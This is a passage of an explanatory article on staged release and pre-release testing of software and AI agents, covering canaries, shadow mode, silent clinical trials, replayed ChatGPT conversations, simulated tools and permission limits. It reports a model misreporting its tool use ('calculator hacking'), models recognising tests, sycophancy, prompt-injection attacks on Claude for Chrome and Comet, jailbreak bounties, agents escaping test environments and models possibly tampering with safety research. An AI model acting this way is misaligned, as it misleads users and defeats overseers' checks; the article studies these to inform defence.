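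Other failures are triggered by an event that affects all users at once. On Christmas Eve 2011, people following Santa's journey on a Google website drove traffic to the company's satellite image service to 25 times its normal peak, according to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*. A canary on an ordinary day would not show whether a new version could handle that load. It would also miss a defect that appears only on 29 February, which would make every rollout group fail at midnight.

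The first group may not include users with rare setups. If one customer in 10,000 has a setup that the new version can't handle, a random canary of 1,000 customers has about a 90% chance of including none of them. One Azure update passed every early stage and then failed in a French region because it conflicted with another component there. Gandalf was still monitoring the rollout, and the failure affected only three subscriptions. Even when the canary includes rare users, an average can hide their failures, so engineers need separate figures for each type of device, region or customer.

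A canary release also can't detect harm that its metrics don't capture, which is how the sycophantic GPT-4o update passed its trial on real users.

A canary detects failures by letting some of them happen. That is acceptable when a web page fails to load and users can reload it. Google notes that its calculations leave out incidents such as data leaks, where even one failure may be too many. To be 95% confident that such a leak happens less than once in a million uses, a team needs 3 million uses without one. A system that leaks on average once in a million uses has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million uses without a leak.

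## How shadow mode and replay test a system on real inputs

Unlike a canary release, shadow mode and replay can test a new version without exposing users to its failures. Shadow mode uses live inputs, and replay uses inputs recorded earlier. The steps are much the same:

1. Copy each real input, such as a customer's request, and give it to the new version.
2. Let the old version deal with the customer as usual.
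3. Block anything the new version tries to do outside itself, such as charging a card or changing a shared database, and record its output instead.
4. Compare the two outputs with each other and, once the right answer is known, with that.

This comparison is more efficient than a canary release because both versions get identical inputs. Suppose the two versions of the booking program give different answers to 200 of 10,000 requests. Staff check those 200 and find that only the old version was right in 120 cases and only the new one in 80. The new version makes 40 more mistakes per 10,000 requests. Staff don't need to check the other 9,800 to find this difference, because both versions make the same mistakes there. To learn how often either version fails overall, they would also have to check a sample of those 9,800.

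Replay is limited to inputs that people have already sent, so replaying Knight Capital's July orders would not have triggered Power Peg.

Shadow mode usually comes after laboratory tests and before live use. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried this order on a simulated robot whose skills they upgraded six times. When new skills went straight into use, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. When each skill first had to pass compatibility checks, tests in an isolated "sandbox" and a period in shadow mode, there were no unsafe activations, but the robot completed 67% of its tasks instead of 73%. The paper reports that shadow mode revealed "40% of upgrade regressions invisible to sandbox evaluation alone".

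### Silent trials in hospitals

Medical researchers call shadow mode a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model being tested uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have an obstruction that will need surgery. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients while doctors treated those patients as usual, without seeing the predictions. The team later compared the predictions with the decisions to operate.

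The table gives the model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random obstructed kidney higher than a random unobstructed one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records kept out of training | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 kidneys | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same 523 kidneys after a repair | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
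| Second silent trial, 711 kidneys, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed, mainly because the file format had changed. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85. The researchers had initially suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more obstructions on the right side, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. More testing on the old records could not have exposed the format problem, because the old images were all JPEGs.

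The figure of 0.85 slightly overstates performance because the researchers had used those same 523 kidneys to find the repair, so they needed a second silent trial on new patients.

Most drops in performance are smaller. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several language-model agents that reads doctors' notes and identifies side effects of cancer immunotherapy. One of its tasks is to determine whether the doctor blamed the treatment for the side effect. The team measured this with F1, a score out of 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The F1 was 0.92 to 0.94 on 263 old notes, but 0.77 on 884 new notes over three months of silent use. Gallifant and colleagues think the system itself is probably sound and attribute the drop to changes in its inputs. The new notes were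 written years later, used different templates and covered a wider range of cases.

The value of a silent trial depends on the quality of its outcome data. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 articles describing such trials between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was true of the patients in the clinic. There are no formal guidelines for running these trials. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both this review and the kidney study, would like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

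### What people would do with the outputs

A silent trial gives no direct evidence of how doctors would respond to a system's outputs, because they never see them. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent use can reveal technical faults and diagnostic errors but can't directly establish whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial that hid its system's outputs from radiologists. This removed the risk of automation bias during the trial, but it also meant the trial couldn't measure how much there would be later. Similarly, a silent trial of Patriot's software could have counted its mistaken classifications but couldn't have shown how often crews would believe them.

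McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, ran both kinds of test at the University Hospital of Zurich. Their model predicted which patients would miss an MRI appointment. In a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments, its AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 on old records. The hospital then used the model for nine months to choose patients for reminder calls. Staff tried to call 274 high-risk patients and did not call another 460. Of the patients they tried to call, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of those they did not.

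The groups were small enough that the calls could still have cut missed appointments by up to about six percentage points without the trial detecting it. Staff also failed to reach 42% of the patients they called. Patients who answered missed fewer appointments than those who didn't (18.4% against 26.7%), but people who answer the phone may be more likely to attend anyway. The silent test could not have predicted this result because it tested only the predictions, not the effect of the calls.

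### Why later inputs go wrong

A prediction about one kidney doesn't change the next patient's scan, but in many systems each step affects what comes next. Suppose the old booking program offered a customer Tuesday, and the customer accepted. The new version, running in shadow mode, would have offered Thursday. The customer never saw that offer, so the new version's next input is a reply to the Tuesday offer. From then on, its inputs come from the old program's conversation with the customer instead of the one the new version would have had.

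If the new version matches the old one on 95% of steps, and the steps are independent, the chance that it is still on the recorded path after n steps is 0.95^n.

| Steps in the task | Still on the recorded path, 95% agreement per step | Still on it, 99% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

If a new version has a 95% chance of agreeing with the old one at each step, independently of the other steps, it would leave the recorded path in nearly two-thirds of 20-step tasks. In practice, disagreements are probably concentrated in difficult tasks, so fewer tasks would be affected. For example, if the versions always agreed on half of the tasks and agreed on 90% of steps in the other half, average agreement would still be 95%, but the new version would leave the path in 44% of 20-step tasks.

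A new version that leaves the recorded path hasn't necessarily failed. Thursday may have suited the customer better, but the recording can't show whether it would have. Engineers can stop the comparison at the first disagreement, which leaves the rest of the task untested. They can return the new version to the recorded path before every step, which tests it only in situations that the old version created. Or they can simulate how the world would have responded, but then the result depends on how accurate the simulation is.

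Driving researchers call a test on recorded drives open-loop, and a test in which the car's own choices determine where it goes next closed-loop. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tested 12 different updates to a driving planner, the software that chooses a car's path. Two release rules based on recorded drives each approved six of the updates, and every approved update scored below the original planner in closed-loop simulation. One update brought the planned paths an average of 1.5 metres closer to the recorded ones over eight seconds, but lowered the closed-loop score from 0.528 to 0.454.

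Only three of the seven updates that got through had declines too large to put down to chance. The recorded drives flagged all four updates that made a second planner collapse. They seem much better at rejecting a terrible update than at confirming a small improvement.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work that gives three reasons for the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results: small errors build up, other road users in a recording don't react, and the car ends up in situations unlike those it was trained on. During replay, a car that would have drifted towards the kerb is back in the middle of the lane a moment later, because that is where the recorded car was, so the test never shows whether it could have recovered. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop scores often penalise a good path for differing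 from the recorded one. Researchers at Waymo, the driverless car company, found that open-loop error tracked closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not between families.

### Replaying conversations before a model's release

OpenAI has used replay to forecast how often a new chatbot model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

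Researchers pick a user's message at random from recent conversations with the old model and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next answer, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. The share of bad answers in each category is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way after release. The researchers then check the forecast by grading real answers from the released model in the same way.

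Replay resets the model to the recorded conversation before every answer, so each answer responds to something a user really wrote. The test therefore never reaches situations that the new model's own earlier answers would have created. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, possibly because chat users mostly steer the conversation themselves. This result might not hold for longer tasks.

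Williams and colleagues compared simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, a set of messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases covered by both methods, the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the older tests in seven (54%). Most of this gap comes from three cases involving extremist content, where the older tests had found no bad answers from any model and so predicted no change. Without those cases, simulation was right in nine out of ten and the older tests in seven out of ten.

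It takes far less effort to assume that each rate will stay where it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance. Simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Developers can't know beforehand which categories are about to change, but they can never foresee a new problem by assuming no change, so simulation is worth having even if its average error is no smaller.

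The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer forecast, too low by a factor of three.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo answers from its own real conversations inside the test environment. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the test environment and the real one rather than changes in what users wrote. With a perfect test environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. As with the kidney images, a technical mismatch caused more error than a change in the people using the system. The researchers say they have since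 corrected what they suspect was the main mismatch.

Replay could also have given an early warning of calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their automated search for new misbehaviour on simulated GPT-5.1 answers, it detected calculator hacking. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts partly after the model's release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the method after the release, and registered a revised set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The first set did not beat the previous-rate forecast either, and its advantage over the older tests in estimating rates was not statistically significant.

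### Variation between releases and rare failures

In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. This supports Google's warning against before-and-after comparisons, which applies equally to judging whether failures cluster after a launch. In the categories that varied most, the rate differed more between models than during a single model's deployment.

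Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI also changed the system prompt and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the system sometimes changed even when the model didn't. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5.1 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, or about 50,000 a week. At that sample size, a misbehaviour that occurs five times in 100,000 answers would turn up only two or three times a week, and counts that small vary a lot even if nothing has changed.

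Rare failures are harder to find. In the researchers' example, a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, so a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. They assume that their search for new misbehaviour can reliably find only behaviours that appear at least ten times, which for this failure would take around 100 million conversations. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias afterwards. Extreme-value forecasts are another way to extrapolate to rare failures. Neither method helps if a new model can do something that no old conversation would prompt it to do.

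Outsiders can use the method with public data, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. When comparing two models, the forecasts were right about which would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

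### Whether models recognise the test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify complete records of the model's work as coming from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with only 5.38% of the records from real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

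Simulated conversations were much harder to tell from real ones. Besides this measure, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned being tested and how often it dwelt on how someone would judge it. On all three measures, the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. In traditional tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends), the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. A developer can therefore trust good behaviour in a simulation more than in a traditional test, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

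### Simulating the tools that a model uses

Researchers can easily keep a chatbot's answers from affecting anyone by not sending them. But a model that edits files and runs programs needs to see the result of each action before choosing the next. If researchers gave an unreleased model access to live systems to provide those results, the test could leak data or damage something.

Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A third model then saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when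 the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% when it had all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

The team had tuned the simulation over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so a different judge might detect flaws that this one missed. A more useful check is whether the model misbehaves as often in simulation as in real use. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own recorded tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. But the sample included only tasks for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code, and these may be easier to simulate than tasks that depend on other companies' systems.

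### When the test reaches live services

Meta sometimes lets software under test call live services, because realistic copies would be too expensive or go out of date too quickly. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the system that recommends posts and videos to Meta's users. Meta records between one in 14,800 and one in 100,000 requests and replays them, usually within four hours, to an old and a new version of one service. Users never see the results, but both versions may call other services that are handling real users' requests at the time.

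These calls have caused failures in the live services. In one case, the service that ranks posts had a defect that could crash a machine if a request timed out at the wrong moment. Ordinary traffic rarely triggered it. Replay changed the timing of the requests and repeated them at a high rate, and live ranking machines began to crash and restart. Staff could see at once which machines were failing, but they could not tell from the crashes which experiment was responsible.

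In the other case, the new version itself sent data in the wrong shape to a shared service that runs Meta's prediction models, and the machines that received the data stopped working until someone restarted them. Replayed requests also made an outdated model look as though it was still in use, which delayed its removal.

Meta now contains these effects in three ways. One is to send the replayed requests to a separate copy of the service, where it can run one. The copies of the ranking service need less than 1% of the live service's capacity. Over 90 days, the machines running them had more than 200,000 abnormal exits, none of which directly affected the live machines. Many of these exits were repeats of the same crash, so there were far fewer defects than exits.

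Where the service has to be shared, automatic monitors stop experiments when they detect sustained trouble. Over three months, they cancelled about 5% of the ranking service's experiments. Monitors of a service's general health stopped experiments a median of about one minute after the first sign of trouble, while those that trace errors to a particular experiment took about two minutes. About four-fifths of the cancellations came from a general monitor, which doesn't identify whether the experiment caused the trouble, so some harmless experiments were probably stopped too. The third measure sends all of an experiment's calls to one small group of machines, so a bad request can't disable machines everywhere.

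During the 81 days after all three measures were in place, experiments kept producing faults, but Meta recorded none of the loss of machine resources that such faults had caused before. Nadgowda and colleagues don't claim that the measures reduced the number of faults. A single malformed request can still disable a machine before any monitor checks it, so they say the live service has to reject bad input before accepting the request.

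## What staged release means for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks over many steps by using tools and changing things outside itself. Developers can test an agent with simulated tools first, but eventually its owner has to let it act on real accounts and files. A canary release limits the harm from a faulty version by limiting how many people use it. This gives less protection against a faulty agent, because a single user can give an agent access to a whole company's records.

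### Why a count of users is not enough

People usually read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, so they have a chance to catch mistakes. An agent may issue a refund or overwrite a record before anyone checks its work. The harm it can do depends on its tools, its spending limit, how long it runs unsupervised, how many copies run at once, and whether people can undo its actions.

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds for 100 customers, and a defect makes the agent pay the largest possible refund over and over. The table shows how much the shop could lose before a person steps in.

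| | Narrow permissions | Wide permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running | 1 | 10 |
| Refunds each copy can pay per hour | 20 | 60 |
| Largest refund | $50 | $500 |
| Time before a person checks | 15 minutes | 12 hours |
| Largest possible loss | $250 | $3.6 million |

The number of customers is the same in both cases, but the possible loss is 14,400 times as large with wide permissions. A combined limit on all the copies would cap the loss at $2,000 a day, whatever the other settings. The shop should put this limit in its payment system, because a defective agent may not follow its instructions.

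People can often undo an action only for a limited time. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and discovers a corrupted address after 60, it can't restore the address from a backup, and it may already have sent parcels to the wrong house. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, contrasts an agent's code changes, which programmers can undo because the system keeps every earlier version, with an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process, which they can't undo.

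Each new tool also gives an agent new ways to fail. Anthropic notes that browser agents can open pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit any of these actions.

Long tasks are riskier than short ones. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an early mistake can spread through later steps and become visible only at the end, and that agents that fix software problems often take more than 40 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, about 5% of five-step tasks and 33% of 40-step tasks would go wrong. A trial of short tasks would therefore make such an agent look much safer than it would be on long ones. Huo and colleagues add that there is no widely accepted measure of how much testing an agent needs.

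### A release plan for a refund agent

In this example, the shop receives 500 refund requests a day: 300 for under $50, 120 for $50 to $200, and 80 for over $200. It counts a refund as a serious failure if the money goes to the wrong person, goes out twice, or breaks the shop's rules. The plan below gives the agent more freedom in four stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Use needed without a serious failure | Time needed |
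|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read requests and record what it would pay | 3,000 requests | 6 days |
| Approved | Propose refunds for staff to approve or reject | 3,000 proposals | 6 days |
| Limited | Pay refunds under $50 by itself, up to $2,000 a day | 3,000 payments | 30 days |
| Wider | Pay refunds up to $200 by itself, up to $20,000 a day | 3,000 payments of $50 to $200 | 25 days |

The limited stage takes the longest because the daily limit allows only about 100 payments, at an average of $20 each. A tighter limit reduces the cost of failures but also means evidence takes longer to collect. Even after the last stage, staff approve every refund above $200.

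By the 3/n rule, 3,000 uses without a serious failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In the limited stage, that means at most one mistaken payment of under $50 every ten days on average, which the shop can afford. The shop might not accept the same rate for $3,000 refunds.

Payments count towards the target only if somebody checks them. Customers will complain if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but probably not if it sends them $40 they aren't owed. If staff check a random fifth of the 3,000 payments and find nothing wrong, they have evidence from only 600, so the upper limit on the error rate is about 1 in 200.

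The read-only stage tests the agent's judgement but not its use of the payment system. For example, the agent might correctly approve and pay a refund, receive no confirmation because the network is slow, and pay it again. That defect can't appear until the agent makes real payments.

The approved stage also tests the staff. Patriot crews could reject the software's classifications, but they had little reason or training to do so. To measure how many mistakes its staff catch, the shop can mix 100 deliberately wrong proposals into the 3,000, with a block that prevents payment. If staff approve 40 of them, they are catching only about 60% of mistakes, and the shop needs to improve the checking before relying on it.

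The shop also needs stopping rules, which it should write before the first stage begins:

- After a serious failure, the agent goes back one stage while engineers find the cause, and its count restarts at zero.
- If the agent makes more than 30 payments in an hour, or tries to pay twice on one order, the payment system blocks it until a person has investigated.
- If staff start rejecting significantly more proposals than before, the agent gets no new permissions until they know why.

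These rules will sometimes hold back a good agent. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 payments has a 26% chance of making at least one in the 3,000 payments of the limited stage. But an agent that makes a serious mistake once in 300 payments has almost no chance of passing that stage.

A change to the agent or its work makes some of the earlier evidence out of date. How many release stages the agent goes back depends on which evidence is affected.

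| Change | What the agent has to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model | Every stage, starting with read-only |
| A new tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | The approved stage, for that tool |
| Reworded instructions | A replay of recorded requests, then a canary release |
| A higher payment limit | The count of payments, for the larger amounts |
| A new country or type of product | Every stage, for those requests |

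An agent is worth testing again after even a small change to its instructions, because a single instruction about length lowered the quality of Claude Code's work.

An agent that repairs customer records could go through similar stages. It might begin by listing suspected errors, then correct a copy of the database, then propose changes to the real one. When it first works alone, the shop could limit it to correcting 200 records a day, save the old value of each and block it from deleting anything. Staff could easily reverse a day's corrections if they noticed the mistakes before other systems had used the data.

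### What published guidance recommends

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for teams that automate their work, describes a similar progression. A workflow first produces only reports. It then shows the changes it would make, writes to a disposable copy if necessary, and finally writes to the live system. GitHub calls the use of a copy "shadow evaluation". Unlike in ordinary shadow mode, the workflow carries out its actions, which can reveal problems such as two runs trying to change the same item. GitHub also recommends saving each prediction when the workflow makes it, because predictions reconstructed later from logs may be wrong.

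*Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, focuses on releasing new versions of an agent. Before release, each version must score well enough on completing tasks, choosing the right tools and avoiding invented facts. It then goes through a canary or similar staged release, with automatic rollback if quality falls. AWS tells teams to trigger a rollback deliberately beforehand, because an untested procedure may not work in an emergency.

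Neither guide sets an exposure target or a spending limit for each stage, so a team could follow both and still give an agent too much freedom after a few dozen successful runs. Rolling back an agent also fixes less than rolling back a web page, because the agent may have taken actions that nobody can reverse, as Lonkar (2026) notes in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*.

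Zheng and colleagues deal more directly with permissions. They rate what an agent can do separately from what its owner allows, much as a company might require a capable employee to get approval for large purchases. Their five permission levels run from agents that act only when a person calls them to agents with delegated authority over whole operations. At the middle level, a person must approve each action unless people can reverse it or limit its effects. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at or below this level. They describe a data-engineering agent, already in use, that has less freedom than its abilities would allow. Under the framework, the company decides what risk is acceptable mainly with questionnaires, so the framework would be stronger if it also required measured failure rates.

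There is little published evidence about agents at the last stage, at least among those that help run online services. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 such systems that use language models. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes. One of those two was tested in a user study and the other in test environments. Neither had been through a controlled comparison in live use, such as a canary release. Companies may have better unpublished evidence.

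### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic took about a year to release its browser agent to all paying customers. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the pilot, which began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers. The agent could read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's own browser, but Anthropic limited its permissions as well as the number of users. Users chose which sites the agent could visit, and it asked for confirmation before risky actions such as purchases. Anthropic blocked some kinds of site, including financial services.

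The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI system in a web page, email or document. In one test, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios, with Claude in a mode that needs fewer confirmations. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic started the pilot with the rate at 11.2% but said it wanted to get much closer to zero before a wider release.

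The 11.2% is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of all tasks that went wrong. But attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 11.2% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 70% chance of at least one success.

By the general release in August 2026, no attack in the original test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company retired that test and used stronger attacks from professional testers. These succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5, an older model, and 16.7% with the best safeguards of November 2025. Newer models with newer safeguards cut the rate to between zero and 0.3%. The older safeguards barely helped against the stronger attacks, so a score of zero today may not last.

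Anthropic says it trains its models on attacks from several sources, including its monitoring of real use. The pilot probably helped with this, but the models also improved a great deal over the same year, and the published results don't separate the two effects. Both announcements report how well the agent resisted attacks, but not how often it made ordinary mistakes, such as filling in a form wrongly. A small trial with real users is especially good at measuring that rate.

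With the general release, Anthropic also made a separate AI classifier the default way to approve the agent's actions. The classifier checks each action against the user's request, and users can switch back to approving actions themselves. The release therefore increased both the number of users and the agent's independence, so if failures rose afterwards, it would be harder to tell which change was responsible. Giving existing users the classifier first would have avoided this problem.

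### Which stage would have caught the Comet attack

People were already using Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent, when a serious weakness in it came to light. *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* reports that a prompt injection attack could instruct Comet to start password recovery for the user's Gmail account. Perplexity tried to fix the problem, but the browser remained vulnerable.

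In a read-only stage, Comet could not have started the recovery. Testers would have found the weakness in its records only if they had shown it malicious pages, because it might have behaved well on harmless ones. Requiring approval for each action would probably have stopped many attacks, since a user who had asked for a summary of a web page would question a request to reset a password. But users who approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests. A rule that only a person can open account-recovery pages would be more reliable.

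A canary release would have been a poor way to find this weakness. Suppose one web page in a million contained such an attack, and 1,000 users' agents each read 20 pages a day. Those agents would encounter an attack about once every 50 days, and the victim would still have to notice and report it. Testers who write their own attacks can try hundreds in a day. Perplexity needed such testing before it let the agent act in users' logged-in accounts.

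### Stages that limit misuse

In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic restricted the model mainly because of what people might do with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

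A stage like this differs from a stage that looks for failures, although both begin with a small group.

| | Stage that looks for failures | Stage that limits misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to admit first | People who will use the system as most later users will | People who are unlikely to misuse it and have a strong need for it |
| When to admit more | When there have been few enough failures in enough use | When safeguards withstand skilled attackers |
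| What a quiet month suggests | The failure rate is probably low | Very little about what other users would do |

On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had previously considered existing safeguards insufficient. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that new classifiers detected requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed them to an older model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of these restrictions.

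Anthropic had chosen the partners partly because it expected them to behave well, so their good behaviour couldn't justify a public release. The relevant evidence came from people trying to defeat the safeguards. In over 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a way of using a model as if it had no safeguards. If every hour of effort had the same chance of success, the 3/n rule would put that chance below about 1 in 333. Ten people working full time could put in 333 hours in less than a week, so this is only moderately reassuring. Britain's AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop them before people use them widely.

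Some stages exist for reasons other than safety. Anthropic also planned to add Fable 5 to its subscription plans gradually because it expected high demand and wasn't sure it would have enough computing capacity.

### Frequent new versions

The refund agent needs 42 days to complete the limited stage and 67 to complete the whole plan. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in mid-April 2026 and was offering Opus 4.8 by 9 June and Opus 5 by August. If new models kept arriving at that pace, and the shop switched to each one and restarted the plan, its agent would never finish.

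The shop can avoid this by continuing to use the old version while the new one goes through the early stages alongside it. The shop then gets each improvement several weeks late, which may be a problem if the old version has a serious defect or its maker withdraws it.

AWS wants to help teams improve their agents' behaviour daily. If a version runs for one day and handles 100 payments without a mistake, the team can conclude only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 33. A team that updates its agent daily has to rely heavily on replay and on the assumption that today's version is much like yesterday's.

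Some agents also change their own instructions, memory or tools as they work. Lonkar proposes that engineers freeze each proposed change, test it on cases that played no part in creating it, and then run a small canary. The new version must also do nearly as well as a fixed earlier version on important tasks. Without this comparison, small losses could add up. If each update can be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the last, twelve updates could lower accuracy by six points. Lonkar gives a mathematical analysis and a simulation, but hasn't tried the method on a real agent. It could be expensive, because people would have to check a fresh set of cases for every update.

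### Users who give agents more freedom

Unsupervised use of an agent can grow even if no new version is released and no new users join. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on Claude Code, its programming agent. The Decoder reports that new users let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

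These users seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That can work well for programming, where they can usually reverse a bad edit, but it would work badly for the refund agent, because the money may be gone by the time someone interrupts.

Growing trust may not explain the whole trend. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, reproduced in The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may have taken time to choose the settings they preferred. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, who would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by February. Such heavy users may have been more willing to give the agent freedom from the start. Anthropic could check this by following the same people over time.

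Anthropic thinks users still give its models less freedom than the models can handle. That may be true on average, but a user's own experience is a poor guide to rare failures. Someone who has had 750 sessions without a disaster can be 95% confident only that disasters happen in fewer than about 1 in 250 sessions, which isn't enough assurance if a disaster means a deleted customer database.

The agent may therefore do more unsupervised work later than it does in the first month of a trial. In the refund plan, the shop can prevent this by not letting individual employees raise the agent's limits. The developer of a general-purpose product can't be so strict, but can count unsupervised actions separately and treat a large rise as a new stage of the release.

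### Harm before public release

Agents can do harm while their developers are still testing them. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had left their test environments and got into other systems. A developer that waits until the public launch to limit an agent's permissions is too late to prevent this.

Developers also use new models for their own work before releasing them. In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

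Anthropic therefore added a stage before widespread internal use. For the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of the model to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Staff began using that version on 24 February, six weeks before the partner release.

One day of review is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a model did something destructive once in 50,000 tasks and the reviewers ran 5,000, they would have about a 10% chance of seeing it. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also reported that early internal versions had taken problematic actions and that it had found problems in its own safety processes after using the model internally. The limits on permissions, spending and unsupervised time should therefore apply as soon as a model gets tools that could affect real systems, and stay in place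 after the review.

### The dispute over learning through release

When it announced the browser pilot, Anthropic argued that internal tests can't reproduce the full complexity of how people browse, and that attackers keep inventing new methods. The kidney model's file-format problem and the Claude Code bug that made the model forgetful both support this, since neither appeared in earlier tests. Anthropic added that the work was more urgent because other companies' browser agents were already appearing.

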